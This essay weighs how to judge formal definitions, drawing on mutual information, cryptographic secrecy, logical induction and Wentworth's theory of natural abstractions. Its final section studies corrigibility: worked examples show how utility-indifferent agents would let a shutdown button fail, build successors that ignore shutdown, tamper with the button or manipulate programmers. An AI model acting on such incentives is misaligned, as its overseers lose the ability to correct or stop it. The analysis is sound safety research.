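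Bell's problem doesn't require a unique measure either. The engineers only need to know whether the visible data contain any information about the secret. Mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are independent, but the same is true of its square and of the largest gap between P(x, y) and P(x)P(y). Even the endless patching would have led to the same condition, because, as one reader noted, X and Y have zero mutual information exactly when every function of X is uncorrelated with every function of Y. Any of these measures would have protected the messages equally well. The fable therefore supports Wentworth's complaint about correlation better than it supports his demand for a single answer.

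Uniqueness is more valuable as insurance for uses that nobody foresaw. If a definition is the only one that fits a concept, it should work for those uses too. In the story, the people who adopted correlation didn't know that a colonel would later depend on it. A researcher who anchors a definition to a known use needs this insurance less, but would still want it.

Everyday concepts are probably not definite enough to single out one definition. For example, another reader complained that variance, the average squared distance from the mean, looks like an ad hoc measure of spread, since one could as well average the distances without squaring them. Suppose A is 1 or −1 with equal probability, while B is 0 three-quarters of the time and otherwise 4 or −4 with equal probability. The average distance from the mean is 1 for both. But A has a variance of 1 and B has a variance of 4, and if we add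 up 100 independent copies of each, the total has a standard deviation of 10 for A and 20 for B. Two replies explained that anyone who works with sums of many independent quantities needs the variance.

For a different use, the unsquared distance is right. If three people live at points 0, 1 and 11 along a road and want to meet with the least total travel, they should meet at the median, 1, for a total of 11 units. Meeting at the mean, 4, would take 14. Both formulas are good definitions of spread, and we can't choose between them from the word alone.

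Mutual information has a similar limitation. Suppose a whole number from 1 to 10 is chosen at random. Learning whether it is odd or even gives 1 bit, and so does learning whether it is above or below 5½. But the second fact is much more useful to someone who has to guess the number and whose penalty is the square of the error. Her expected penalty is 8.25 if she knows nothing, 8 if she knows whether the number is odd, and 2 if she knows which half it is in. Wentworth kept mutual information despite this example. He argued that rough size is relevant to more things elsewhere in the world than oddness is, an idea he develops in his work on abstraction.

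### An eavesdropper with a limited computer

Another reader's objection returns to the secret messages. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input into a string of fixed length. It is quick to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it. Let X be a random string of 256 bits. If no two inputs give the same output, then hash(X) determines X, and the two have 256 bits of mutual information. (Real hash functions have some collisions, which reduces this slightly.) Yet a person who sees only hash(X) would have to try about 2²⁵⁵ inputs, on average, to find X. The reader's own version compares hash(X) with hash(X+1) after somebody has deleted X. These two strings also have high mutual information, but no observer with realistic computing power could discover the connection.

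The reader suggested tracking whether a definition includes too little or too much. Correlation misses links that an enemy could exploit, while mutual information includes links that no real enemy could exploit. For Bell, the second kind of error is safe but requires a lot of key. Shannon showed that secrecy against an enemy with unlimited computing power requires a key as long as the message, used only once.

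A defender of mutual information replied that it has a precise practical meaning: the maximum rate at which a noisy channel can carry messages. The critic answered that a channel that hashes everything put into it has perfect mutual information but is almost useless for communication. They were describing different tasks. Mutual information is the right quantity for a channel that only adds noise, or for an eavesdropper with unlimited computation, but not for an eavesdropper with an ordinary computer.

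This case also counts against a different test of a definition. *Math That Clicks*, an essay on how to formalise concepts, recommends a two-way match between concept and formula, in which "the concept should jump out of the math". Correlation does badly on this test, because someone who saw only the formula would think of straight lines, not information. Mutual information does well, because its formula visibly counts the bits saved, but it is still the wrong measure for someone who needs to know what a limited enemy can learn.

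### How cryptographers defined secrecy

Cryptographers had faced this problem long before Wentworth wrote his fable. In a public-key system, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt it. The encrypted text and the public key together determine the message, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could always work it out. A designer who insisted on zero mutual information would have to reject every such system.

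Early designers relied on a weaker property, that the encryption function should be hard to reverse without the secret. In *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) objected that a function that is hard to reverse on typical numbers might be easy to reverse on English sentences. They also objected that it might hide a message as a whole while giving away part of it, even every other bit.

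They wanted to use encryption for playing cards by telephone, as the title of an earlier version says: *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information* (1982). If a player can work out the suit of a hidden card, the game is ruined. Richard Lipton had pointed out that in an existing scheme for telephone poker, a player could easily compute one bit of information about the hidden cards. Like zero correlation in the fable, being hard to reverse was a sensible property, but some systems that had it were unsuitable for this use.

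Goldwasser and Micali replaced it with the stricter requirement that anything an adversary can efficiently compute about the message from the encrypted text must be something they could have efficiently computed without it. More exactly, let g be a function of the message, such as the suit of a card, and let p be the probability of its most likely value. Blind guessing can be right with probability p, which is 1/4 for the suit of a random card. An adversary who sees the encrypted text, and whose computing resources grow no faster than some fixed power of the key length, must not do noticeably better. This has to hold for every g and every probability distribution over messages.

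A system that always encrypts a message the same way can't meet this requirement. There are only 52 cards, so a cheat could encrypt each one with the public key and see which result matches. Goldwasser and Micali therefore made encryption random.

A toy version of their scheme uses the number 21 = 3 × 7. Some numbers below 21 are remainders left when a square is divided by 21, as 4 is for 5² = 25. The sender encrypts a 1 by picking at random from 1, 4 and 16, which are such remainders, and a 0 by picking at random from 5, 17 and 20, which are not. The receiver, who knows that 3 is a factor of 21, divides the number by 3. A remainder of 1 means the sender encrypted a 1, and a remainder of 2 means a 0. A real system would replace 21 with a number hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows an efficient way to tell the two groups apart without knowing that number's factors. Goldwasser and Micali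 assumed that no efficient way exists and proved that, under this assumption, their scheme meets the requirement.

Each encrypted number completely determines its bit, so the mutual information is the full 1 bit, the same as with no encryption. The scheme is therefore worthless by Shannon's measure, even though it hides everything by the measure that matters to the card players.

The use also has to determine what the adversary can do, in addition to how much computing power they have. In the toy scheme, multiplying an encrypted number by a square changes the number but not the bit inside it. For example, 17 × 4 = 68, which leaves 5 when divided by 21, so 5 and 17 encrypt the same bit. An attacker who has intercepted 17 and can get other numbers decrypted can submit 5 and learn the bit. The 1984 requirement assumes an adversary who only reads, and cryptographers have since written stricter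 requirements for adversaries who can do more.

There is good evidence that the definition is right for adversaries who only read. Cryptographers have proved it equivalent to a requirement with a different motivation, in which the adversary names two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and must be unable to tell which. When two definitions with different motivations pick out exactly the same systems, either one is less likely to be an accident of wording. This is close to what Wentworth wants from uniqueness, but cryptographers could prove the equivalence only after somebody had specified the adversary.

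### Information for a limited learner

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, applied the same idea to learning, with the aim of selecting training data. A developer wants to know how much a model with a given computing budget can learn from a dataset, before knowing which tasks the model will face. Older measures seem to give absurd answers. For example, they imply that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games from the rules alone, learned almost nothing. This is because AlphaZero started from a very short description, and under standard theory deterministic computation can't meaningfully add information.

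Their definition considers every program P that runs within a time limit T and assigns probabilities to the possible values of the data X. For each program, they add its length in bits, |P|, to the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help, E[log₂ 1/P(X)]. The program with the smallest total is P*, and it gives two quantities:

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

S_T is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with time T can extract. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to the same observer. Pure noise has high H_T but almost no epiplexity, because a short program that treats all strings as equally likely predicts it as well as any other. A string that repeats 01 has little of either. To have high epiplexity, data must contain patterns that take a long program to describe but save more bits in encoding the data than the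 program takes up.

A pseudorandom generator shows the difference between observers. It stretches a short random key into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from noise. If it turns 256 random bits into a million, the string's Shannon entropy is still only 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to polynomial time, the string's time-bounded entropy is close to its full length, while its epiplexity is barely more than a constant.

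This definition does fairly well on the test of uniqueness. The two parts have equal weight because both are numbers of bits and their sum is the length of one complete message. The definition deliberately leaves the time limit T open, because T describes the observer. Measuring epiplexity in practice leaves more choices open. Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate it with neural networks in two ways, one based on how a network's error falls during training and a more rigorous one based on the differences between a teacher network and a student. The first method, which is simpler, typically gives larger numbers, but the two often rank datasets similarly. That may be enough for choosing between datasets, but not for someone who needs the number itself.

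Finzi and colleagues also warn that epiplexity does not indicate whether the structure in the data is relevant to a particular task. A developer who already has a task in mind needs a different measure.

The word "epiplexity" has already acquired another meaning. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), which concerns how much a system learns per joule of energy, appeared a month later and uses the word for two quantities. One is the mutual information between a system's internal state and a variable that describes its environment. The other is the compute-bounded quantity, for tests in which that variable is not accessible. The paper keeps the two definitions separate, but the quantities can differ widely. A system that stored only a collision-free hash of a random description of its environment would have the maximum mutual information, even though it couldn't use what it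 had stored.

### Logical induction: one criterion, many algorithms

In all these examples, the aim was a single measure. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a definition that many different algorithms satisfy, so it is a good test of whether uniqueness is the right standard.

They were studying uncertainty about facts that one could work out but hasn't yet, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty. Under its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because any statement implies every mathematical truth. A perfect reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

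The authors admit that it isn't clear what would count as a solution. They collected 17 desiderata from earlier work, including these:

- A computer can calculate the probabilities.
- In the limit of unlimited thinking time, the beliefs are logically consistent.
- If nobody can efficiently predict the digits of π, the claim that a distant digit is a 7 gets a probability of about 10%.
- Of the claims that get a probability of 30%, about 30% turn out to be true.
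- The reasoner expects her future beliefs about a hard problem to be more accurate than her present ones.
- Nobody can, in practice, make unlimited money by betting against the reasoner.

Garrabrant and colleagues designed their method to satisfy only the first and the last of these. They then proved that it satisfies ten others, including the four in between. Of the remaining five, one is incompatible with the rest, two concern efficiency and are not met, and two are unclear.

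The core of the definition is the rule against losing bets, which treats probabilities as prices in a market that opens every day. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 50%. As the market runs, a slow process of deduction produces proofs. A trader exploits the market if her possible losses are bounded but her possible gains are not, where "possible" means consistent with what has been proved so far. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy exploits them.

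Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, she has spent $5 by then, which is the most she ever risks. Each further share costs her 50 cents and is worth $1. After 1,000 days she is $500 ahead, and her profit keeps growing, so these prices fail the criterion.

Similar arguments produce the other desiderata. If the price of some sentence kept swinging between less than 40 cents and more than 60 cents, a trader could buy one share at 40, sell it at 60 and repeat, without risking more than 40 cents. The price of every sentence must therefore settle down. Now suppose the market kept selling "this digit of π is a 7" for 5 cents. About one share in ten would pay $1, so a trader would make an average of 5 cents on each, and if she limited how many unsettled shares she held, she would exploit the market. A market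 that satisfies the criterion therefore can't keep underpricing these shares.

A set of requirements may also have no solution, and then writing it down achieves nothing. The key theorem of *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the work, is that a solution exists in this case. For any process of deduction, some computable sequence of beliefs satisfies the criterion.

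Many price sequences satisfy the criterion. Changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether it holds, because exploitation requires unlimited profit, which nobody can make in finitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property closure under finite perturbations. The criterion also allows different limiting probabilities for sentences that can be neither proved nor disproved. These probabilities must lie strictly between 0 and 1, but the theorem that establishes this doesn't determine their values.

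Some choices in the criterion could have been made differently. "Logical Induction" counts a strategy as efficient if its running time grows polynomially, partly because this class is convenient for proofs, and notes that a stricter limit would give less capable reasoners that run faster. It also requires strategies to respond continuously to prices, to deal with sentences such as "I am true if and only if my price is less than 50 cents". A footnote describes the exact class of strategies as somewhat arbitrary and lists the features that matter.

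A reader asked Wentworth whether it was arbitrary to suppose that only one definition could fully solve a problem. He replied that equations can specify a whole set as exactly as they specify a point. The equation x² + y² + z² = 1 has infinitely many solutions, which together form a sphere, and it is complete if a sphere is what one wanted. Someone who wanted a circle but had reasons only for the sphere might add z = 4x − y, which cuts a circle out of it, but this would be ad hoc because nothing favours that plane over any other. Even a fuzzy concept can pass his test if the fuzziness of the mathematics matches that of the intuition.

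By this standard, the fact that many algorithms satisfy the logical induction criterion does not make it ad hoc. The properties that Garrabrant and colleagues derive from the criterion hold for all of these algorithms, so a person who wants to prove theorems about good reasoning never has to choose between them. But the choice matters to someone who wants to know today how likely Goldbach's conjecture is. Some of the algorithms price "1 + 1 = 2" at zero for the first million days, and the criterion gives no reason to avoid them. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their guarantees hold only in the long run or in the limit, and they call their algorithm theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical.

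Uniqueness is therefore not necessary, since the theorem prover can work with the whole set, and it isn't sufficient either, since Shannon's reasoning leads to a single formula that would make a cryptographer reject every public-key system. A better test is whether every definition that satisfies the list would serve the use. Correlation's three properties fail this test for secret messages, and the logical induction criterion passes it for theorems but not for forecasts. However, the test requires naming the use, so it gives up Wentworth's protection against unforeseen uses. When a list fails, the researcher needs another reason to narrow down the definitions, and a second use of the same concept may provide one.

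## Using several uses at once: abstraction

Wentworth formalises a concept for one use-case, carries the constraints he finds there over to the next, and finally looks for one definition that covers every use-case. Shimi summarised this as starting with one application and unifying later, and Wentworth added that the later applications are necessary. He generally doesn't expect to clear up a concept with fewer than three use-cases, and he compares the process to triangulating a point on a map.

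He takes the use-cases one at a time because the important constraints are easier to recognise in context. Suppose the concept is abstraction, a summary of a system that keeps what matters for some range of questions and drops the rest. A mouse fleeing from a cat has to track the cat's position and direction, but not each of its hairs, because noise drowns out the effect of a single hair before it reaches the mouse. This suggests that distance is important. In a computer chip, an engineer can usually ignore the exact voltages and think of a logical circuit, since each gate turns a slightly wrong voltage back into a clean 0 or 1. Small deviations disappear within a few steps here too, though distance in metres has little to do with it. Comparing the two cases suggests asking how many steps a detail survives.

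One commenter asked how to choose the use-cases, since a good choice should reduce the number needed. The commenter thought they should be as independent of each other as possible, but saw no easy way to measure that. Wentworth replied that he looks for cases that feel as different as possible while still seeming to involve the same phenomenon. For goal-directedness, for example, it took two quite different applications to rule out both the definition that covers every policy and the one that covers none.

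Wentworth's rule is less helpful for judging whether the use-cases involve a single phenomenon at all. If they require different definitions, the researcher may not have made a mistake, because one word can refer to several things.

### General and single-purpose definitions

Not every project needs a general definition. In an earlier exchange with Shimi about goal-directedness, Wentworth thought the concept matters mainly because people have goals and an aligned AI has to do what people want. Shimi was asking whether AI systems must be goal-directed, and whether making them less so would make them safer. Wentworth agreed that this was useful, but advised Shimi to find a better name for his notion if it wasn't meant to cover many of the things people call goal-directedness. He thought that working out what the notion was would also help Shimi to formalise it.

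Wentworth advised Shimi, if he did want a general theory, to collect many examples and uses and work out what unifies them. Wentworth made the same distinction in his own work. A general theory of abstraction has to work for as many uses as possible, but a definition for one or two problems may not have to be general, and finding out what it does need could save him from having to build a general theory. Shimi then conceded that he was probably after the ordinary concept, since many of his examples drew on humans, though he still expected to learn more from simpler systems.

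Suppose a developer builds a detector for systems that resist shutdown and calls its score "goal-directedness". Her colleagues may take a low score to mean that a system has no goals, when it only means that the system doesn't resist shutdown. A narrower name would prevent this, and would help readers notice when a discussion moves from resisting shutdown to having goals.

Wentworth also wants general definitions because proxies fail under optimisation, the problem he raised about Shimi's formulas. In his example in *Why Agent Foundations?*, planners reward a Soviet factory for the number of nails it makes and get tiny, useless ones, so they reward it for weight instead and get lumps of steel. He expects a definition that holds up under optimisation to appear in many instances of a concept, so he searches by comparing instances. His final test is to show, by proof and experiment, that whatever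 satisfies the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

### Wentworth's first definitions of abstraction

Wentworth's stated purpose in starting his work on abstraction was to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world allows small summaries of large systems and that many different minds, human and artificial, learn to use the same ones. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) describes how this purpose led to the theory. To run the test, Wentworth needed a tool that takes a system and returns its abstractions, so that he could check whether different neural networks share them with each other and with people.

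In his early work, an abstraction was the information that stays relevant far away. Suppose a message passes along a line of people, each of whom hears only the person before. The information they have about the original message can't increase along the line or fall below zero, so it must settle at some level. If the message has two bits, everyone might repeat the first correctly but have a 10% chance of changing the second. After 20 people, the second bit is right with a probability of only 50.6%, hardly better than a coin toss, while the first is intact and is therefore the abstraction.

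In Wentworth's summary of his telephone theorem, information passed along such a line is either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run, and it is conserved only by quantities that are exactly equal in different parts of the system.

This form suited the tool. Calculating directly what one part of a wooden chair reveals about another requires a probability for every combination of states of its patches, and 20 patches with 10 states each have 10²⁰ combinations. Looking for conserved quantities means solving equations instead, which is still hard but much more manageable. But Chan and his co-authors consider the theorem much narrower than Wentworth's summary suggests.

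The theorem also requires a choice of what counts as far away, and a different choice can give a different abstraction. Two later definitions need only the joint probabilities of the variables X₁, …, Xₙ:

- Resampling: pick one variable at random, redraw it from its probabilities given all the others, and repeat this many times. Whatever information about the original values survives must have been in at least two places. If ten people know the same password and each also has a private random number, redrawing destroys the private numbers but never the password.
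- Minimal latents: a latent variable is a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. The abstraction is the smallest latent variable that makes X₁, …, Xₙ independent of each other once its value is known. "Smallest" means that any other latent variable with this property contains all the information in it.

Wentworth argued that the abstractions from the telephone theorem and the minimal latents both contain only redundant information, which is information that survives resampling. Chan and colleagues found this agreement promising, but the arguments were only sketches, and Wentworth told them that the proof sketch for one resampling theorem was wrong. Here he was using several guesses about the concept to work out what it was, while its stated use stayed the same.

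### The critique of 2023

Chan and his co-authors found four reasons in Wentworth's writing for wanting a theory of abstraction:

- If AI systems share human concepts, alignment may mostly mean pointing a system at the right one. If they don't, researchers may have to make them use human concepts.
- A theory of what agents value has to say what the values are about. People value apples and music, not arrangements of particles.
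- A standard for good abstractions might help researchers to judge definitions of other concepts, such as agency.
- Interpretability researchers need to know which things in the world the parts of a network correspond to.

The existing definitions served some of these uses better than others. The theorems had the same weakness as mutual information against a limited eavesdropper. A network that contained a human concept only in scrambled form would still count as sharing it. But when people say shared concepts would make alignment easier, they mean that translating between the network's concepts and ours would be feasible. Wentworth agreed, and said he had mainly been working on this gap for the past month.

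The definitions also depend on how one divides the world into variables. Suppose two particles are either both near position +10 or both near −10, each with a small independent error. We can tell from either position which side the particles are on, so this information is redundant. If we instead describe the particles by their midpoint and the gap between them, we can tell the side only from the midpoint, so the information is no longer redundant. Wentworth answered that the local structure of the universe strongly favours some divisions, and that it makes no sense to mix distant patches of space into one variable. One of the critics replied that physicists routinely describe large groups of particles by their centre of mass, and that many overlapping local changes of description can add up to a global one.

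Another objection was that the telephone theorem applies only at infinite distance. The speed of a rotating gear matters to someone a few feet away, but noise destroys information about it before it reaches another galaxy. Most useful abstractions are like the gear's speed, and Wentworth accepted that the theory had to cover finite distances.

The theory also did not pick out individual concepts. A gear's speed and its temperature are both redundant, but so is any weighted sum of the two. According to the hypothesis, minds use speed and temperature rather than arbitrary mixtures of them, but the mathematics defined only the redundant information as a whole. Wentworth had also called it "basically proven" that, in most physical systems, the information relevant to distant parts can be summarised in far fewer dimensions than the system itself has. The theorems do not cover the number of dimensions,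 and he admitted that he had been overexcited.

Chan and his co-authors worried most about the original purpose. Almost two years after Wentworth announced the project, nobody had run a major test of the hypothesis. Wentworth replied that he had done some simple checks on small image-recognition networks, and that he runs experiments when they help him find the right answer, not to build a defensible case. He also avoids adding formality until he knows it is the right kind.

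This is a reasonable precaution against drift, but it makes errors harder to find, because a critic must refute every reading of a loosely stated claim, while a single counterexample is enough to refute a precise one. Wentworth, for example, had hoped to show that abstractions lead to probability distributions of a convenient mathematical form. His proof turned out to be wrong, and he told Chan and his co-authors that he now thought the whole statement was 80% likely to be false.

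Later that year, in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth wrote that he hoped researchers would understand agency and abstraction well enough to do interpretability that generalises robustly, and then look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target to aim the AI at. But he regards this as one of many possible plans, and works on obstacles that many of them share. That explains why he wants a general theory, though it also makes it harder to tell when a definition is good enough.

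### Natural latents and translation

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different latent variables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from the question of when Alice can be sure that her concept is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of his can work out hers.

They assume that the two agree on how to split the observations into parts X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

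- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Once Λ is known, neither part gives any further information about the other.
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Either part alone is enough to determine Λ.

For example, suppose a mint makes two types of coin, which land heads 30% and 70% of the time. Alice takes a coin of unknown type and flips it in two batches of 1,000. The batches are independent given the type, so the type mediates between them. Either batch also reveals the type almost with certainty, since one type gives about 300 heads and the other about 700. The type is therefore a natural latent, up to a tiny error. The result of the first flip is not a natural latent, because the second batch doesn't reveal it.

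Wentworth and Lorell prove that, if both latents mediate, Alice has her guarantee exactly when her latent is natural. For the "if" part, suppose Bob's latent mediates and Alice's is redundant, so that hers equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Once Bob's latent is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Alice's latent is then independent of itself, which is possible only if it is constant given Bob's latent, so Bob's latent determines hers. For the "only if" part, Bob may use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob may also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ as well, which makes it redundant.

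The theorem also allows for errors, which addresses the complaint about infinite limits. Redundancy holds to within ε if H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for each part, so on average at most ε bits of uncertainty about Λ remain after seeing either part.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The bias mediates perfectly between two batches of 1,000 flips. The median of the first batch shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this median, nearly all of it from coins that are almost fair. According to the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about it. The true figure is about 0.04, so the bound holds but is loose.

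The median isn't a natural latent, because it leaves the batches dependent. If both batches are mostly heads, a first batch with 900 heads still suggests about 900 in the second. Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias itself to be approximately natural in cases like this. But no finite batch reveals the exact bias, so Alice has to round it. Rough calculations, which are not in the paper, give these errors for two batches of 1,000 flips:

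| Alice's latent | Uncertainty about it after one batch | Information the batches still share once it is known |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the bias is above one half | 0.04 bits | 2.9 bits |
| Which of 10 equal intervals contains the bias | 0.3 bits | 1.0 bit |
| Which of 100 equal intervals contains the bias | 2.3 bits | 0.01 bits |

No choice of intervals makes both errors small. More flips make an interval easier to identify, but they don't solve the problem because they also let the batches share finer detail within it. Alice can still translate the ten-interval version fairly well, since Bob's knowledge of the exact bias leaves her at most about 0.6 bits of uncertainty out of 3.3, but her latent is far from meeting the mediation condition. The definition fits concepts with a few well-separated values better than quantities that vary smoothly.

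The theorem doesn't answer two of the objections from 2023. Alice and Bob must still agree on a split into X₁ and X₂, and "a function of" still doesn't mean a function anybody can compute in practice. The theorem also doesn't imply that natural latents are common. An exact one exists only if the two parts are independent given some quantity that each part determines on its own, and many systems have no interesting quantity like this.

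The 2025 paper presents translation as the use and the two conditions as its consequence. The "only if" part supports this order because it shows that nothing weaker would guarantee translation. But the definitions that Chan and his co-authors described in 2023 already contained both ideas, with redundancy in resampling and mediation in minimal latents. Researchers hoped from the start that different minds share concepts, but the exact theorem about translation came later. The definition therefore partly passes Wentworth's own final test, because a property that people expected of shared concepts turned out to follow from it.

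Wentworth and Lorell also suggest uses they didn't design the definition for. A scientist might use it to check whether her concepts will carry over into future theories, as Newtonian gravity carried over into general relativity. They also expect systems with limited capacity to represent natural latents, since a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates. Neither suggestion is a theorem, and the second would need experiments.

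Between one and ten other full-time equivalents work on this topic, according to the *Natural abstractions* entry in a survey of alignment research. Besides natural latents, the entry lists Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts*, another account of which latent variables a model should contain. Researchers could usefully apply both theories to the same simple cases, such as the two types of coin. If the theories picked out the same latents for different reasons, this would be evidence for both, much as the proof that two definitions of secrecy are equivalent was for cryptographers. *Convergence of abstractions*, a research page from the group Dovetail, describes a use close to Wentworth's, pointing an AI at its own representation of human values. The group is looking for an algorithmic theory, which might address the problem of scrambled concepts.

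### Abstractions of computations

In February 2023, six weeks before the critique appeared, one of its authors, Erik Jenner, proposed a definition with particular tools in mind. His *Research agenda* (2023) names two main applications, automating interpretability and mechanistic anomaly detection. The second means checking whether a network handles a new input by the same mechanism as earlier ones. A detector can do this without any person understanding the mechanism, so Jenner doesn't require an abstraction to be easy for humans to understand, even though the ordinary word might suggest that requirement.

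Jenner describes a computation by a set M of memory states and a function s that turns each state into the next. An abstraction f assigns a summary to every state. It is consistent if some function s′ on the summaries satisfies

f(s(m)) = s′(f(m)) for every m in M.

A summary is consistent if summarising after a step gives the same result as taking a step with the summary. Suppose a program adds 3 to a counter at each step. "Odd or even" is a consistent summary because each step switches it. "Above 100 or not" is inconsistent because the current summary doesn't determine the next one. Neither 50 nor 99 is above 100, but the next step takes 50 to 53, which is still not above 100, and 99 to 102, which is.

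Two useless abstractions also pass this test. One keeps the entire memory, and the other gives every state the same summary. Jenner therefore adds that the abstraction should be as small as possible and should help predict the aspects of the output that one cares about. He admits that the vagueness of these goals hides much of the difficulty.

One of his open questions was whether a unique smallest abstraction always exists. He soon found that it does in his framework, and that the proof is trivial if only some feature of the final output matters. In that case, a state's summary can be the feature that the program will eventually produce from it. This summary never changes while the program runs, so it is consistent, and any other consistent summary that predicts the feature must contain it.

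But the smallest abstraction is then just the program's answer, with no information about how the program reaches it. It meets every condition on the list but is useless for interpretability. Jenner didn't regard the result as important progress, and he had already warned that he might need further criteria to capture a program's internal structure. Anomaly detection suggests one such criterion, which is that the abstraction should give two runs different summaries if the network reaches the same output by different mechanisms. This requirement follows directly from the use, but it isn't among his desiderata.

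A possible reason is that the agenda is only partly anchored. Jenner looks for a general framework for all computations before turning to the tools. He argues that more kinds of computation provide more examples to test a definition on, and says he will specialise if the general case proves too messy. A commenter objected that almost all useful abstractions leak, meaning they sometimes predict wrongly, and estimated only a 20% chance that a safety result requiring exact consistency would be useful. Jenner agreed about the leaks, but thought it reasonable to begin with exact cases as long as the insights carry over to approximate ones. He started working on approximate cases soon afterwards, and in June 2023 he published a comparison of related methods for analysing networks.

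Jenner's and Wentworth's definitions can differ in what they keep. Suppose a program stores a counter in a single memory cell and uses it to choose its next output. If the variables are the memory cells, Wentworth's natural latent omits the counter, because no other cell records it. Jenner's consistent abstraction may have to include it to predict the output. If the variables are instead the whole memory at two successive times, both carry information about the counter, so Wentworth's definition can keep it too. Jenner guessed that one core idea covers both program subroutines and things like flowers, but he called it speculative that the two approaches would converge.

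## When the requirements conflict: shutdown and side effects

Each new requirement rules out more definitions, and eventually none may be left. The best-studied example in alignment is the design decision about which utility function to give a capable AI agent so that people can still switch it off. Staying in operation is a convergent subgoal, so almost any utility function gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown.

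*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) called an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. The paper began by informally describing such an agent as one that tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports the fault. It also preserves the programmers' control when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

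They then narrowed the problem to a single shutdown button and wrote down what a utility function U would have to do. In their list, U_N stands for the programmers' first, possibly flawed, attempt to state their goals:

1. U must give the agent an incentive to shut down if somebody presses the button.
2. U must not give it an incentive to prevent the pressing of the button.
3. U must not give it an incentive to press the button itself, or to cause anyone else to.
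4. U must give it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent should maximise U_N.

Soares and colleagues wanted a model simple enough to analyse mathematically that would still show the difficulties of correction. They weren't planning to install this button in real systems. Even the numbered list of requirements omits repairing a broken button, which appears only in the informal description.

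### An agent that is indifferent to its button

Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the agent, shutting down is worth 1, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent expects 5.5. Blocking the button would guarantee it 10, so it would give up anything less than 4.5 to do so. If shutdown is worth 20 instead, the agent has an incentive to get the button pressed, and if it can't reach the button itself, it might do harm on purpose to alarm the programmers into pressing it. Setting the value of shutdown to exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only until the agent's prospects change. If it finds a way to get 50 from normal operation, it has a reason to block the button again.

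Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed a way round this. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI then has a reason to take control of the detonator or the person, and Armstrong's remedy was to make it indifferent. The version in the 2015 paper, which he co-wrote, adds a correction that changes with the agent's prospects. The agent takes an action a, sees whether anybody presses the button, and then acts again. Its utility is U_N if nobody presses, and U_S + f(a) if somebody does. Here U_S is a utility function that rewards shutting down, and the correction is

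f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

With the numbers above, f = 10 − 1 = 9. If p is the probability of a press, the agent's expected utility is p(1 + 9) + (1 − p)10 = 10 for every p, so it gains nothing by changing p. It still shuts down when somebody presses the button, because by then f is fixed and only U_S depends on what it does next.

Now suppose the wire to the button is corroding and repairing it would lower the agent's utility by 0.1. If the agent repairs it, normal operation is worth 9.9, the correction falls to 8.9, and the agent gets 9.9 whether or not anybody presses the button. If it does nothing, it gets 10. So it lets the button fail, which violates the informal requirement about repairs.

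The numbered requirement on successors fails in the same way. In the paper's example, the agent writes software to control the heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machines obey a shutdown command lowers the agent's utility by 0.1, and that U_S is −1,000 if they keep running after a shutdown. If the agent leaves out the safe software, the correction becomes 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, so it still expects 10 whether or not there is a shutdown. It therefore leaves the software out to gain the 0.1. Soares and colleagues prove that it will do so however small the gain and however low the value of U_S.

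The formula can also make the agent tamper with the button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10, and the correction raises the value of a press to 10 as well. The agent now expects 10 either way, so it builds the arm, which breaks the ban on causing a press. If somebody else had built an arm that pressed the button after heads, the agent would remove it, which breaks the ban on preventing a press. The danger is that programmers might tend to shut the agent down after events it rates as very good news, which would give it an incentive to change the programmers.

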